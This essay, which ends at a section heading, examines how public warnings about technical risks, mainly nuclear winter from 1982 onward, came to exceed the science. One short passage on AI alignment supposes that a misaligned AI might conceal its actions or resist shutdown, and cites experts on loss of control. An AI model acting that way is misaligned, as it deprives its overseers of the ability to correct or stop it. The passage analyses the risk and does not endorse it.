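# When public warnings about a technical risk run ahead of the science: nuclear winter, pesticides and AI alignment

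## What it means for a warning to run ahead of the evidence

Scientists and campaigners sometimes warn the public of a danger before researchers have settled how likely it is, how much harm it would do or when it would arrive. They have done this with the smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war, the pesticide DDT, the gases that thin the ozone layer, and a strain of swine flu that appeared at an American army base in 1976. Since about 2023, lawmakers have heard similar warnings about advanced artificial intelligence. Governments have responded to such warnings with bans, treaties and, for swine flu, a mass vaccination campaign. Some of the estimates behind the warnings later changed a great deal.

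A public warning runs ahead of the evidence when the speaker claims more certainty, severity or precision about a danger than the research at the time supports, even if the danger later proves real.

A warning can go beyond the evidence in its certainty, severity or precision. For example, engineers might find water seeping through an old dam and report a 5 to 30 per cent chance that it will fail within fifty years, with a failure expected to flood about forty houses by the river. A councillor who announces that the dam is going to fail claims more certainty than the report supports. Another who accepts that the dam may well hold, but says a failure would put the whole town under water, overstates the severity. A newspaper that names 2047 as the year of the collapse claims too much precision.

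Precision is the easiest of these to overlook, because an exact figure looks careful. If a reporter pressed the engineers for a best guess, they might say 18 per cent, which is within their range. This is a point estimate, a single number given for an uncertain quantity without its range. A reader who sees only that number cannot tell whether the range was 17 to 19 per cent or 5 to 30 per cent.

### Unsupported and untrue

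Exceeding the evidence is a different fault from being wrong, because a claim can turn out to be true or false whether or not the evidence supported it when someone made it.

| | True in the end | False in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Well supported when stated | Sound warning | Reasonable mistake |
| Poorly supported when stated | Right without sufficient grounds | Unfounded alarm |

The bottom row of the table contains the warnings that run ahead of the evidence, including those that turn out to be right.

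One physicist's work on nuclear fission, over less than a year, comes close to filling all four cells. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born refugee in New York, later told the story on tape, and his "Reminiscences" in *The Intellectual Migration* give the details. In January 1939 he learned that Otto Hahn, a German chemist, had found that a uranium nucleus breaks in two when it absorbs a neutron. Szilard reasoned that the fragments would be too heavy for their electric charge and must throw off spare neutrons. If enough came out, they would split more nuclei and release more neutrons, in a chain reaction that might lead to a bomb. He told Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, that uranium very likely did emit neutrons in this way. He was right, but he had only an argument for it, and nobody had yet seen such a neutron. (He said it in private and wanted secrecy, so this was not a public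 warning, but a private claim can outrun its evidence in the same way.)

On March 3, Szilard and a colleague, Walter Zinn, exposed a piece of uranium to slow neutrons from a block of beryllium with a gram of radium inside it, and looked for the faster neutrons expected from fission. They saw them within an afternoon. Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia and a team in France found the same, and OSTI, the US energy department's office for scientific information, gives the yield as about two neutrons for each one absorbed. These results moved Szilard's January claim up a row in the table because they added evidence for it, but they did not change whether it was true.

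The next case was a false conclusion drawn from real data. Szilard, Fermi and Herbert Anderson tested uranium in water, found that the uranium emitted more neutrons than it absorbed, and were inclined to conclude that such a system would sustain a chain reaction. George Placzek, a visiting physicist, told them they were wrong. Water also absorbs neutrons, so they would have to remove some of it, but with less water the uranium would absorb more neutrons without splitting. A strict judge might still put this case in the bottom row, since a visitor could find the gap in their reasoning.

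The case of indium comes closest to the last cell. In 1938 Szilard considered indium as a candidate for a chain reaction because it had more radioactive forms than expected. After two weeks of experiments, he could explain the extra forms without supposing that neutrons split indium. If he had announced his suspicion, he would have raised an unfounded alarm, but he announced nothing.

The outcome of a single warning is weak evidence of whether the speaker was justified in giving it. Judging that requires a record of what researchers knew at the time.

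### False alarms and missed warnings

A person deciding whether to warn can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a warning about a harm that does not come, and a missed warning is a failure to warn about one that does. Unless the evidence improves, making one error less likely makes the other more likely.

Toxicologists meet this trade-off whenever they test a chemical on animals. They must choose how far the number of tumours has to exceed what chance would produce before they call the chemical a cause. Under a strict standard, they will seldom blame a harmless chemical but will more often pass a harmful one. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, draws on studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, to argue that scientists should consider the practical consequences of error when they set this standard and when they characterise and interpret their data. Rudner (1953),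 in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, had argued more generally that because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough. He held that how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

Other philosophers answered that scientists can report a probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act. That seems sensible when an official has the full report. It fails if the probability never reaches the person deciding, which can happen when a public warning exceeds its evidence.

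In research, a false alarm is usually more embarrassing than a missed finding. Colleagues waste time building on a mistaken result and its author's reputation suffers, whereas another laboratory can later find what the first one missed. For an official responsible for public safety, missing a real danger may be the worse error, at least where the harm is large and irreversible.

This difference came up between Szilard and Fermi early in 1939, before either had done the experiment. Szilard asked Rabi to tell Fermi that physicists ought to keep the possibility of a chain reaction secret, above all from Germany. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!", and Szilard and Rabi went to his office to ask why. Fermi said there was a remote possibility of a chain reaction, and when Rabi asked what he meant by remote, he said 10 per cent. Rabi replied that this was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may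 die of it", and that he would get excited if a doctor gave him the same odds of dying from pneumonia.

Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative about the possibility of a chain reaction. Fermi thought this meant playing the possibility down, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would happen and taking every precaution. In *Wintry Doom* (2022), an AIP essay on nuclear winter, the historian Spencer Weart quotes fellow historian Lawrence Badash's comment that Fermi was thinking about a scientific phenomenon, while Szilard had moved on to the political consequences.

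Rabi accepted Fermi's estimate of 10 per cent but objected to calling it remote. Whether a 10 per cent chance is low enough to justify forgoing a precaution depends on how bad the harm would be and how burdensome the precaution is. Szilard was asking physicists to accept a real burden by withholding their results while rivals published. After the French team did publish, he was the only one in the Columbia group who still wanted to hold back.

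The story needs some care as evidence because Szilard told it years later, when he knew how things had come out. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an If Anyone Builds It web page by campaigners against the development of superhuman AI, uses it to argue that people who dismiss radical technologies as "nuts" can be caught out by progress. That is true, but people retell this episode because Szilard was right, and a few months later he was ready to believe in a water-and-uranium system that would not work. The page also describes Fermi as losing the argument over secrecy, but in the spring of 1939, at least, he won it, and the Columbia papers appeared in print that April. Although Fermi played down the danger, he had set up his own experiment to investigate it.

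An afternoon's measurement ended the dispute over the neutrons, but most public warnings concern harms that nobody can check so easily. Carl Sagan, the astronomer whose 1983 article brought nuclear winter to a mass readership, called damage to the atmosphere "an experiment that can be performed once, at most". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call a similar problem in AI policy the "evidence dilemma". Officials may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, but they may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

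### How a careful finding becomes a stronger claim

Nobody has to lie for a warning to exceed its evidence. Often someone along the way takes one kind of statement for another.

A hazard is something that can cause harm, while risk is how likely and how large the harm is at a given exposure. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classifies hazards by whether a substance or activity can cause cancer under at least some circumstances. It places both tobacco smoking and processed meat in Group 1, "carcinogenic to humans", because it finds convincing evidence that each causes cancer, but long-term smoking carries a much higher risk of cancer than long-term consumption of processed meat (IARC, 2025).

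The names of the IARC groups can also be misread. In the autumn of 2025, an IARC working group classified the weedkillers atrazine and alachlor as "probably carcinogenic to humans", based on limited evidence from people and stronger evidence from animals and laboratory systems. "Probably" describes the strength of the evidence that the chemicals can cause cancer, not the chance that someone who handles them will get it. A headline writer who confuses the two mistakes a hazard for a very large risk.

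Scenarios cause similar trouble. A scenario is a set of assumptions from which someone calculates consequences. The *Annex I Glossary* of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, describes scenarios as "neither predictions nor forecasts". In the panel's usage, reproduced in CPUC's *Reference Sheet of Climate Adaptation Terms*, a prediction is an attempt to estimate what will actually happen, usually with probabilities. Suppose a modeller assumes that a war burns a hundred cities and computes the cooling that follows. Her physics may be excellent, but her result doesn't show how likely the war is or whether it would burn a hundred cities. The forty flooded houses below the dam are also a scenario, and they become part of a prediction only when combined with the 5 to 30 per cent probability.

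The speaker's purpose also matters. Advocacy is public argument for a particular decision, while an assessment body is a panel or agency charged with weighing the evidence rather than campaigning. IARC leaves policy recommendations to other organisations, and the report that governments commissioned from Bengio and colleagues makes no specific ones. According to AIP, the scientists who announced nuclear winter in 1983 did so with the explicit aim of promoting arms control.

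Knowing what kind of speaker made a claim does not settle whether it is right. In 1975 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, a clear example of an assessment body, concluded that the climatic effects of a nuclear war would probably stay within normal variability. The atmospheric scientist Paul Crutzen later worried that the panel had focused on dust and had not fully accounted for smoke. The panel had also written that it could not rule out more dramatic changes, and this caveat has held up better than its conclusion.

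Some documents partly report scientific opinion and partly encourage action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) presents a scientific consensus on research priorities and is "not a policy document", but the organisers of the meeting behind it aimed to drive investment into that research.

### AI alignment, and what to ask of each case

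AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers intend. A misaligned system fails to do this, and a capable one might conceal what it was doing or resist shutdown. The gravest warnings concern loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only at extreme cost or not at all. Experts disagree widely about such scenarios. Bengio and colleagues report that some consider them implausible, while others think that even human extinction is a plausible result. In February 2026, Bengio's group judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities. By July, Casper and Mindermann had described behaviour that undermines human control as a major practical obstacle to safety testing and an early sign of loss-of-control scenarios.

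Three questions apply to these warnings and to each of the older ones. The first is what effect the warning had on policy. Officials usually have several reasons for a decision, so the answer depends on what they would have done without the warning. The second is how the estimate changed afterwards. It may be revised up or down because of new data, better models or the correction of an error. The third is what happened to the credibility of the people who gave the warning, meaning how far their audience continued to see them as competent and honest. A scientist can lose credibility with colleagues, officials or the public while keeping it with the others.

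## How a preliminary calculation became a public warning: nuclear winter, 1982–1984

The idea of nuclear winter began as a by-product of research on ozone. The editors of *Ambio*, an environmental journal of the Swedish Academy of Sciences, planned a special issue for 1982 on the effects of nuclear war and asked Paul Crutzen to cover the atmosphere. He and John Birks, of the University of Colorado, started with ozone because nuclear fireballs make nitrogen oxides, which destroy it. The journalist Jonathan Schell had recently argued in the *New Yorker* that a war could end human life mainly by destroying ozone. But as Brian Martin recounts in a 1988 study of the controversy, Crutzen and Birks's model showed no significant loss of ozone. The superpowers had replaced many of their largest bombs with greater numbers of smaller warheads, whose fireballs carry less nitrogen oxide into the upper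 air.

The two men then considered smoke. According to AIP, Crutzen had recently been in Brazil collecting samples from burning forests. Their quick calculations suggested that the fires of a nuclear war could make enough smoke to absorb a large fraction of the sunlight, and they put "twilight at noon" in the title of their 1982 paper. Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024), in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, credit them with the first outline of how this smoke would affect the atmosphere, but note that they did not address temperature.

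Richard Turco, an atmospheric scientist at R&D Associates, a California company, realised that losing the sunlight would also mean losing heat. Physics Today's *Atmospheric calculations suggest a nuclear winter* (1983) credits him with the phrase "nuclear winter". He joined Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman and James Pollack, of NASA's Ames Research Center, and Carl Sagan to work out how cold it would get. Their paper is usually called TTAPS, after their initials.

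Pollack, Toon and Sagan already had a method they could use. When the Mariner 9 spacecraft reached Mars in 1971, a dust storm covered the planet. The dust was absorbing sunlight high in the atmosphere, which warmed the air there and cooled the ground. The three later calculated how much volcanic dust should cool the Earth. Sagan (1983) reported in *Nuclear Winter*, an article in the Sunday newspaper supplement *Parade*, that their result, a fraction of a degree, agreed well with measurements. This was a fair reason to trust the method, but less reason to trust its results for burning cities, because soot is black and absorbs light that volcanic dust would mostly scatter.

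### What the model calculated and left out

*Nuclear winter* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1983) combined a war scenario with a model of airborne particles and a model of light and heat. The baseline scenario was a war of 5,000 megatons, equal to 5 billion tons of TNT, in 10,400 explosions. Just over half of the total yield came from explosions at ground level, which throw up dust, and a fifth of the total yield hit urban or industrial targets, which burn.

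Sagan (1983) listed the assumptions about smoke in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, an essay for *Foreign Affairs*. In the baseline, 12,000 square kilometres of inner city burn, the fire consumes 10 grams of material per square centimetre, and 1.1 per cent of that rises as smoke, which gives about 13 million tonnes. The suburbs contribute much more, about 124 million tonnes, because 230,000 square kilometres of them burn. Forest fires bring the total to around 225 million tonnes. Howard Maccabee, a physician and former president of Doctors for Disaster Preparedness, reported that total in *Nuclear Winter*, a critical article published in the magazine Reason in 1985.

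The particle model then calculated how long the smoke and dust would stay in the atmosphere, and the last model simulated how light and heat would move through a single column of air. The calculation was therefore one-dimensional, so conditions could change with height but nothing could move horizontally. In the baseline run, the average temperature over land in the Northern Hemisphere fell to −23 °C after three weeks and took three months to rise back above freezing.

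A single column cannot represent gaps in the smoke, so Turco's group assumed that the smoke covered the hemisphere evenly from the start of the war. For a given amount of smoke, an even layer blocks the most sunlight overall. Suppose such a layer lets through 5 per cent of the sunlight. If the same smoke covered only half of the hemisphere, twice as thick, that half would get 0.25 per cent of its sunlight and the clear half would get all of it, so the average would be about 50 per cent. Turco and colleagues expected the smoke and dust to encircle the Earth within one to two weeks, so the assumption is least realistic at the beginning.

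The model also had no wind to carry warm sea air over the land. The authors acknowledged in the text that the oceans would moderate the cold, but Martin observes that most readers relied on the abstract and tables, which featured the extreme results for land. The calculation also used a year's average sunlight, so it had no seasons, and Sagan was drawing an inference when he told *Parade* readers that the cold would come "even for a summer war".

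Sagan was franker about these limits in *Foreign Affairs*, where he explained that the model was one-dimensional and that air circulation might reduce the cooling by some 30 per cent, from about 40 °C to 30 °C. He then ignored this correction in the rest of the essay "to provide a small margin of safety". Other simplifications led the model to understate the effects. For example, it assumed that rain would wash particles out of the whole lower atmosphere, but the upper part of that layer may be very dry, in which case smoke there would last longer.

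The group ran several dozen scenarios, and the most surprising was an attack of 100 megatons, less than one per cent of the world's arsenals. 1,000 warheads of 0.1 megatons each explode over city centres, and the land stays below freezing for two months. The land gets nearly as cold as in the baseline war, which has fifty times the explosive force, because the amount of smoke depends on what burns. Maccabee calculated that the baseline put only about twice as many explosions over cities.

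The scenario for the smaller war also used assumptions that produced more smoke. Maccabee objected that Turco's group had doubled the combustible material for it. Sagan's notes to the *Foreign Affairs* essay don't fully support this, since they give 10 grams per square centimetre for inner cities in both cases. But they put the share of material rising as smoke at 3.3 per cent, up from 1.1 per cent in the baseline, which tripled the smoke from the same fires. Martin adds that people easily misread this scenario as showing that any 100-megaton war would cause a nuclear winter. Based on the models of the late 1980s, he thought a militarily realistic attack of that size would burn relatively few cities and probably cause little cooling.

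### The order of events

The group presented its findings to almost 100 scientists for outside review at a closed meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 22 to 26 April 1983. That same month, the organisers of a conference planned for Washington that autumn hired a public relations firm, Porter & Novelli, to publicise the findings. The firm's chairman later told the magazine *Science Writers* that the campaign had cost $100,000, and described efforts to get coverage in *Parade* and on the *Phil Donahue Show*. These details come from *Reason*, whose writer thought the arrangement disreputable but was quoting the firm's own account.

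Scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory made a separate check in the summer of 1983. The laboratory designs nuclear weapons, and its scientists had no obvious interest in helping the disarmament movement. *LLNL Study of the Global-Scale Physical Effects of a Nuclear Exchange* (Tarter, MacCracken and colleagues, 1983), with preliminary findings dated 15 August, considered a war of about 5,300 megatons. The National Security Archive (2024), which collects declassified documents, reports that the scientists expected the light reaching the ground in the Northern Hemisphere to fall by 90 per cent or more and continental land to cool by up to 30 °C. The study was internal, so it could not reassure the public at the time, but it is good evidence that the TTAPS result was not simply what campaigners wanted to hear. However, it could do little to settle how much of a city would burn,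 because both groups had to assume that figure.

Toon, Ackerman and Pollack had a more immediate worry because they worked for the government. According to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, which draws on a biography of Sagan, the director of Ames was terrified of antagonising the Reagan administration. Pollack telephoned Sagan, who persuaded the director to drop his objections. The astrobiologist David Grinspoon, whose father was a close friend of Sagan's, says that Sagan was not a major scientific contributor to the paper and that his colleagues needed his public profile for the controversy they expected.

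The *Parade* article appeared on Sunday, 30 October. Smithsonian magazine puts the supplement's circulation at more than 10 million, while Martin puts it at 30 million. The Washington conference opened the next day. In *'The Dark Nuclear Winter'*, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader described a large hotel room with "very few empty chairs and very many television cameras". The main attraction was a television link with scientists in Moscow.

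The conference's steering committee had kept nuclear strategy off the programme because it thought the subject would detract from "the central scientific message", but it came up during questions. Martin quotes an exchange in which Nader asked whether a country that struck first would be inviting its own destruction. Sagan said that this was a policy matter he did not want to discuss at length. When Nader pressed him, he answered that if Nation A made an effective first strike on Nation B, there was an excellent chance that Nation A had "thereby committed suicide". Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford ecologist and the conference's spokesman, was less guarded. Reason quotes him as saying that there was "simply no question" that a nuclear war of any size would have catastrophic long-term effects, and so no need to wait for more research.

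TTAPS and a companion paper on biology came out in *Science* on 23 December, nearly eight weeks after the *Parade* article. Sagan wrote his *Foreign Affairs* essay, published that winter, while both papers were still in press. In it he argued that the superpowers should cut their arsenals to a small percentage of their existing size.

### The *Parade* article beside the *Science* papers

The companion paper, *Long-Term Biological Consequences of Nuclear War* (1983), had 20 authors, led by Ehrlich and including Sagan. The table compares its conclusions and those of TTAPS with what Sagan told the public.

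| Subject | *Parade*, 30 October | *Science*, 23 December |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | Land at −25 °C in the baseline war | Land at −15 to −25 °C in many wars of several thousand megatons |
| Smallest dangerous war | The threshold is "very low"; 100 megatons on cities would do | 100 megatons would be enough |
| Certainty | More than 100 scientists have scrutinised the results; the overall conclusion "seems to be agreed upon" | The results are "necessarily imprecise" |
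| Population | "would be reduced to prehistoric levels, or less" | "conceivably could be reduced to prehistoric levels or below" |
| Extinction | "a real possibility" | "cannot be excluded" |

The temperature claim is the least troubling. Sagan gave only the cold end of a range, which made the result look more precise than it was. But he tied the figure to the baseline case, and his practical message does not depend on it. By the estimate he cited in *Foreign Affairs*, a fall of 12 to 15 °C would by itself wipe out American wheat and corn, so even the 30 °C fall that he thought circulation might allow would be a disaster for farming.

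The threshold is harder to defend. In *Foreign Affairs* Sagan wrote of "an indication of a very rough threshold" at a few hundred explosions over cities, or 2,000 to 3,000 large ones at ground level. The *Parade* version dropped that qualification. It also measured the threshold in megatons. Although 100 megatons was a small part of the world's arsenals, it meant a thousand warheads on city centres, which is not a small war in any ordinary sense. Martin objects that Turco's group chose scenarios that produced fairly similar amounts of soot from very different amounts of explosive, which made nuclear winter seem less sensitive to the choice of targets than it might be. Later researchers discounted or qualified the idea of a sharp threshold.

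The critics were wrong here too. Maccabee complained that Sagan and Ehrlich had not mentioned in their public presentations that the results depended on burning cities, but Sagan had explicitly told *Parade*'s readers that the 100-megaton war consisted of airbursts over cities and that smoke from the fires caused the cold.

The claim that other scientists agreed went furthest beyond what anyone could check. Almost 100 scientists had attended the Cambridge meeting, and others may have seen the work elsewhere, so "more than 100" may be a fair count of the people who looked at the calculation, but looking at it did not mean endorsing it. Sagan thanked the physicist Edward Teller, among others, for discussing or reviewing his *Foreign Affairs* essay, yet Teller argued in print the following year that others had exaggerated the danger. Sagan also wrote in that essay that a National Academy of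 Sciences panel had "come to similar conclusions", but the Academy's research council did not issue its report until December 1984. Sagan then treated the report as an endorsement, and Jonathan Katz, a physicist on the panel, wrote to the *New York Times* to object that the panel had emphasised very large uncertainties.

*Parade* presented the same facts about human survival as *Science*, but with more certainty. Effects on the population that "conceivably could" happen in *Science* "would" happen in *Parade*. In *Science*, extinction "cannot be excluded", which means only that the biologists had found no way to rule it out. In *Parade* it is "a real possibility", which sounds like a judgement that it might well happen. The biologists had also based their case on a more extreme war than the baseline, with 10,000 megatons and unfavourable assumptions about the smoke. *Parade* readers had just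 read a description of the 5,000-megaton war and had no way of knowing that the biologists had assumed a worse case.

The extinction claim in *Parade* had already appeared in both *Science* papers, with weak support. Martin found that Ehrlich and his co-authors raised it only in their summary and conclusion and did not explain how everyone would die. He offers Tasmania as a counterexample because it is in the Southern Hemisphere, where the cooling would be mildest, and has hydroelectric power and enough sheep to help a modest population through a failed harvest. Peer review does not guarantee that a paper's calculations support every sentence in it, and on this point the warning went beyond the evidence before it reached a newspaper.

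Some of the caveats did reach the public. Sagan told his readers that coasts would be milder, that a major ice age was unlikely and that nobody could test the theory by experiment. He granted that his group might have missed something and that the effects might be "more modest than we calculate". In the next sentence he said that further, unrecognised harms were possible and, from experience, "even likely". He then asked what the conservative assumption was when billions of lives were at stake.

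This is Szilard's idea of conservatism. It is defensible for someone deciding what precautions to take, but it gave a one-sided description of the evidence. Readers learned that the group might have "severely underestimated" how long the cold would last. They also learned that winds would thin the clouds over the north, but not that Sagan had a preliminary estimate of how much this would help. They did not learn that the model was one-dimensional, or that it spread the smoke evenly over half the planet from the beginning.

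### Did the authors bypass peer review?

In 1986 Russell Seitz, an associate of Harvard's Center for International Affairs, criticised Turco's group in *The National Interest*, a conservative foreign policy journal. A version of the article also appeared in the *Wall Street Journal*. Seitz called the work "worst-case analysis run amok" and the affair a politicisation of science.

The evidence contradicts him on the narrow question. The Cambridge meeting was an unusual kind of review, but outside criticism did change the paper. Michael MacCracken, one of the leaders of the Livermore study, told Martin that the draft assumed a baseline war of 10,000 megatons and got the density of the smoke wrong by a factor of two. After comments came in, the revised draft corrected the error and halved the size of the war. The two changes cancelled out, so the baseline cooling stayed the same, which also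 shows how much freedom the authors had in choosing a war scenario. The paper then went through *Science*, which uses its own referees.

Critics have a better case about the timing. In *Reason*, Maccabee called it very unusual to pay for and launch a publicity campaign before a study is in print, and said most scientists consider such arrangements destructive of honest inquiry. He offered no evidence for the claim about most scientists. But for almost eight weeks, anyone who doubted the *Parade* article had to take Sagan's word that other scientists agreed with it, because the paper was not yet available and the review had taken place in private. A scientist who wanted to object publicly during the Washington conference would have had to respond to a television broadcast without a published paper to check.

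Neither side behaved well when the argument turned personal. Turco dismissed Seitz as a stock investment consultant "now dabbling in atmospheric physics", a description Martin found inaccurate in several respects. Seitz had quoted several eminent physicists disparaging the TTAPS study, and Martin wrote to ask them whether they had said these things. Katz confirmed that he had called nuclear winter humbug. Richard Feynman could not remember whether his quotation was exact, and Freeman Dyson did not believe he had made the remark Seitz attributed to him.

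Seitz reported that a Soviet scientist had mocked the group's models as toys, and named Kosta Tsipis of MIT as his source. The TTAPS authors replied that the transcript of the Cambridge review meeting contained no such remark and that Tsipis denied the story. In a memo written in January 1987, Tsipis remembered a milder comment. During a discussion of the one-dimensional model, a Soviet scientist had said that they could not use climate models as if the war itself would not disturb the atmosphere. Tsipis thought Seitz had mistaken this for a criticism of more advanced, three-dimensional models, which Seitz denied. Tsipis and Sagan had agreed to simplify the published denial because the distinction would be hard to explain to readers of the *Wall Street Journal*. If Tsipis's memory was right, someone had raised a basic weakness of the model in front of other scientists, but the public heard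 only the denial.

Victor Weisskopf, another MIT physicist, could not recall telling Seitz that the science was "terrible". He thought he might have said "unreliable". In June 1987 he told Martin that "unreliable" was still the right word because nuclear winter was "not yet proved", though it had become "rather plausible".

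## How and why the nuclear winter estimates changed, 1984–2026

Three years of new modelling had lowered the estimates by the time Weisskopf called nuclear winter "rather plausible". The estimates rose again from 2007, and since 2018 researchers have disagreed about whether a small nuclear war would noticeably cool the climate. Most of these changes come from one or two steps in a long calculation.

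### From warheads to harvests

A nuclear winter estimate starts with an assumed war, in which the number of weapons, their power and their targets determine how much land burns. Modellers multiply that area by the combustible material per square metre and by the share of it that burns to get the fuel consumed. A small fraction of the fuel becomes smoke, which contains soot, the black carbon particles that absorb sunlight. Modellers then estimate how high the smoke rises and how much of it rain removes. The remaining smoke blocks sunlight and cools the ground, and the cold, dim light and lack of rain reduce harvests.

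The height of the smoke largely determines how long it lasts. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, explains that rain and contact with the ground remove particles from the troposphere, the layer where weather happens, within days or weeks. In the stratosphere above it, the air gets warmer with height, which suppresses vertical mixing, so particles can stay for years.

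A simple version of the dimming step shows how sensitive the result is. Physicists measure the thickness of a smoke layer by its optical depth:

optical depth = (mass of smoke ÷ area covered) × light blocked per gram

If 150 million tonnes of smoke (1.5 × 10^14 grams) spreads evenly over 2.5 × 10^14 square metres, roughly the area of the Northern Hemisphere, each square metre of ground has 0.6 grams of smoke above it. If each gram blocks the light falling on 5 square metres, the optical depth is 3, and e^−3, or about 5 per cent, of direct sunlight gets through.

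If the fires consume half as much fuel and half as large a share of the smoke survives the rain, the optical depth falls to 0.75 and about 47 per cent of the direct sunlight gets through, more than nine times as much as before. Doubling both factors would matter much less at first, because the original layer already blocks 95 per cent of the light, but the thicker smoke would take longer to clear.

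Errors multiply along with the factors. If six factors were each uncertain by a factor of two, and the errors were unrelated, the product would typically be uncertain by a factor of five to six. If all six errors pointed the same way, the answer would be wrong by a factor of 64. The National Academies committee concluded that the overall uncertainty grows at every step from the war to its effects on society. Very thick smoke is a partial exception, because an error in its quantity hardly changes the darkness. The committee considered the climate models fairly robust compared with what scientists know about urban fires, at the start of the chain, and human behaviour, at both ends.

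### Oceans, seasons and rain

The US National Research Council's report of December 1984 assumed a war of 6,500 megatons, somewhat bigger than the one Turco's group had assumed, and 180 million tonnes of smoke, somewhat less than theirs. The modelled cooling was 10 to 20 °C. Turco's group had calculated about 35 °C for the middle of continents, or roughly 25 °C after allowing for the oceans. The National Academies note that the smoke ranged from 20 to 650 million tonnes across all the council's scenarios.

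Researchers replaced the single-column model of 1983 with three-dimensional models, which divide the atmosphere into boxes and calculate how air, heat and smoke move between them. Wind, seasons and gaps in the smoke could now affect the result.

SCOPE, an international scientific committee on environmental problems, drew on this work for an assessment published in 1986. Turco, Ackerman, Crutzen and MacCracken, who was from Livermore, helped write it. According to the summary reprinted in *Recent Assessments of the Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War* (Turco, 1986), the effects depended heavily on the season. After a war between spring and early autumn, land under dense smoke could cool by 20 to 40 °C within days, and average summer temperatures across the northern mid-latitudes could drop to those of autumn or early winter. After a winter war, many places might have only a severe winter.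 These estimates partly supported Sagan's inference about a summer war, though the average cooling was milder than his.

The other large change was in the assumed effect of rain. SCOPE assumed that rain would remove 30 to 50 per cent of the smoke within a day. According to the magazine Discover (1992), the original group had expected 75 to 90 per cent to stay up because they thought oily soot would repel water. Nobody had measured how much smoke rain would remove over a burning city, and SCOPE described its assumption as "a major uncertainty in all current assessments".

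Some of the new physics suggested more severe cooling. Black smoke absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and rises, a process researchers call self-lofting. Several studies suggested that this could carry smoke from the upper troposphere into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out.

Estimates of how much fuel would burn moved in both directions. In 1985 Richard Small and Brian Bush calculated that attacks on rural targets would burn 10 to 100 times less material than earlier studies had assumed. The SCOPE report questioned their assumptions and raised the figure again by a factor of about 10. The revision changed the climate forecast only a little, because most of the soot would come from cities and industry, but the two estimates show how far careful researchers could differ over one input.

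Thompson and Schneider (1986) gave the lower estimates the name "nuclear fall" in *Nuclear winter reappraised*. As AIP summarises their argument, they expected this fall to be ruinous and thought an apocalyptic winter unlikely. SCOPE's own summary also compared the smoky summer to "fall or early winter", so the phrase is less of a refutation of the earlier work than it sounds. Turco, writing about much the same research, said the theory stood on "a much firmer scientific basis than ever before". In November, Seitz (1986) told *Wall Street Journal* readers in *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'* that the theory had been "laid to rest".

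Turco's argument was stronger on the mechanism, since the three-dimensional models also produced severe cooling. But their lower figures undercut the most extreme public claims, though cooling on that scale could still ruin harvests. By 1990 the five original authors had lowered their own estimate of the cooling, as Browne (1990) reported in *Nuclear winter theorists pull back*.

### The Kuwait oil fires

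In January 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraqi forces began setting fire to Kuwait's oil wells. Sagan, Turco and Crutzen made a forecast that people could check within months. On 22 January, as the first wells burned, Sagan told viewers of ABC's *Nightline* that they expected effects "very similar" to those of Tambora, an Indonesian volcano whose eruption in 1815 led to crop failures in North America and Europe. He said such suffering "seems to be in the cards" for South Asia. Eight days later, according to the Dallas Morning News' *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (1992), he wrote in the *Los Angeles Times* that the smoke could cool much of the Northern Hemisphere and demonstrate the nuclear winter theory.

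The danger to South Asia was a failed monsoon. In summer the Tibetan plateau heats the air above it, which rises and draws in moist ocean air that brings rain. If smoke cooled the plateau by even a degree or two, the rains might stop. Turco calculated that the smoke could reach the upper troposphere and that new smoke would replace whatever the rain removed for as long as the wells burned. Some people thought they might burn for three years.

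The monsoon did not disappear. Kuwait was at times about 11 °C colder than normal and Bahrain had its coldest May on record, but the cooling was local. Discover gives several reasons. Most of the smoke rose only about 3 km. Some wells gave off white smoke, so the smoke as a whole was about half as dark as expected, and the sun warmed and lifted it less. The particles mixed with water, which probably helped rain remove them. Firefighters put out the last of the 650 fires in November.

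Other scientists had expected something like this. *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted* reports that the British Meteorological Office and a Livermore team under MacCracken forecast little effect on global temperatures. MacCracken compared the worst plausible cloud to a bad day at Los Angeles airport. Small, who had produced the low estimate of rural fuel, correctly predicted that most of the smoke would stop rising at about 3 km. Because forecasts differed so much, Sagan's statement on *Nightline* was more certain than the evidence justified, and it also turned out to be wrong. Turco blamed television, where "all the contingencies get dropped out". That may explain the missing caveats in two minutes on *Nightline*, but it is a weaker excuse for a newspaper article.

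How far the failure counts against nuclear winter is harder to settle. Turco called comparisons between the Kuwaiti fires and nuclear winter "irrelevant" because the fires made less than 1 per cent as much smoke as a full-scale nuclear war would. He was right about the difference in size, but he had applied scaled-down versions of the same methods to the fires, and Sagan had offered them as a demonstration. The fires were good evidence that the group had overestimated how black oil smoke is and how well it resists rain, but so little of the smoke started much higher up that they were poor evidence about smoke that does.

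Later wildfires provided that evidence. Eos (2019), the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reported that researchers had used smoke from the 2017 Canadian wildfires to test the models behind nuclear winter simulations, and had confirmed that sunlight lifted the smoke into the stratosphere. So self-lofting happens if a fire first gets dark smoke high enough. Whether a burning city would get smoke that high became the main dispute after 2018.

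### Smaller wars and longer cooling, from 2007

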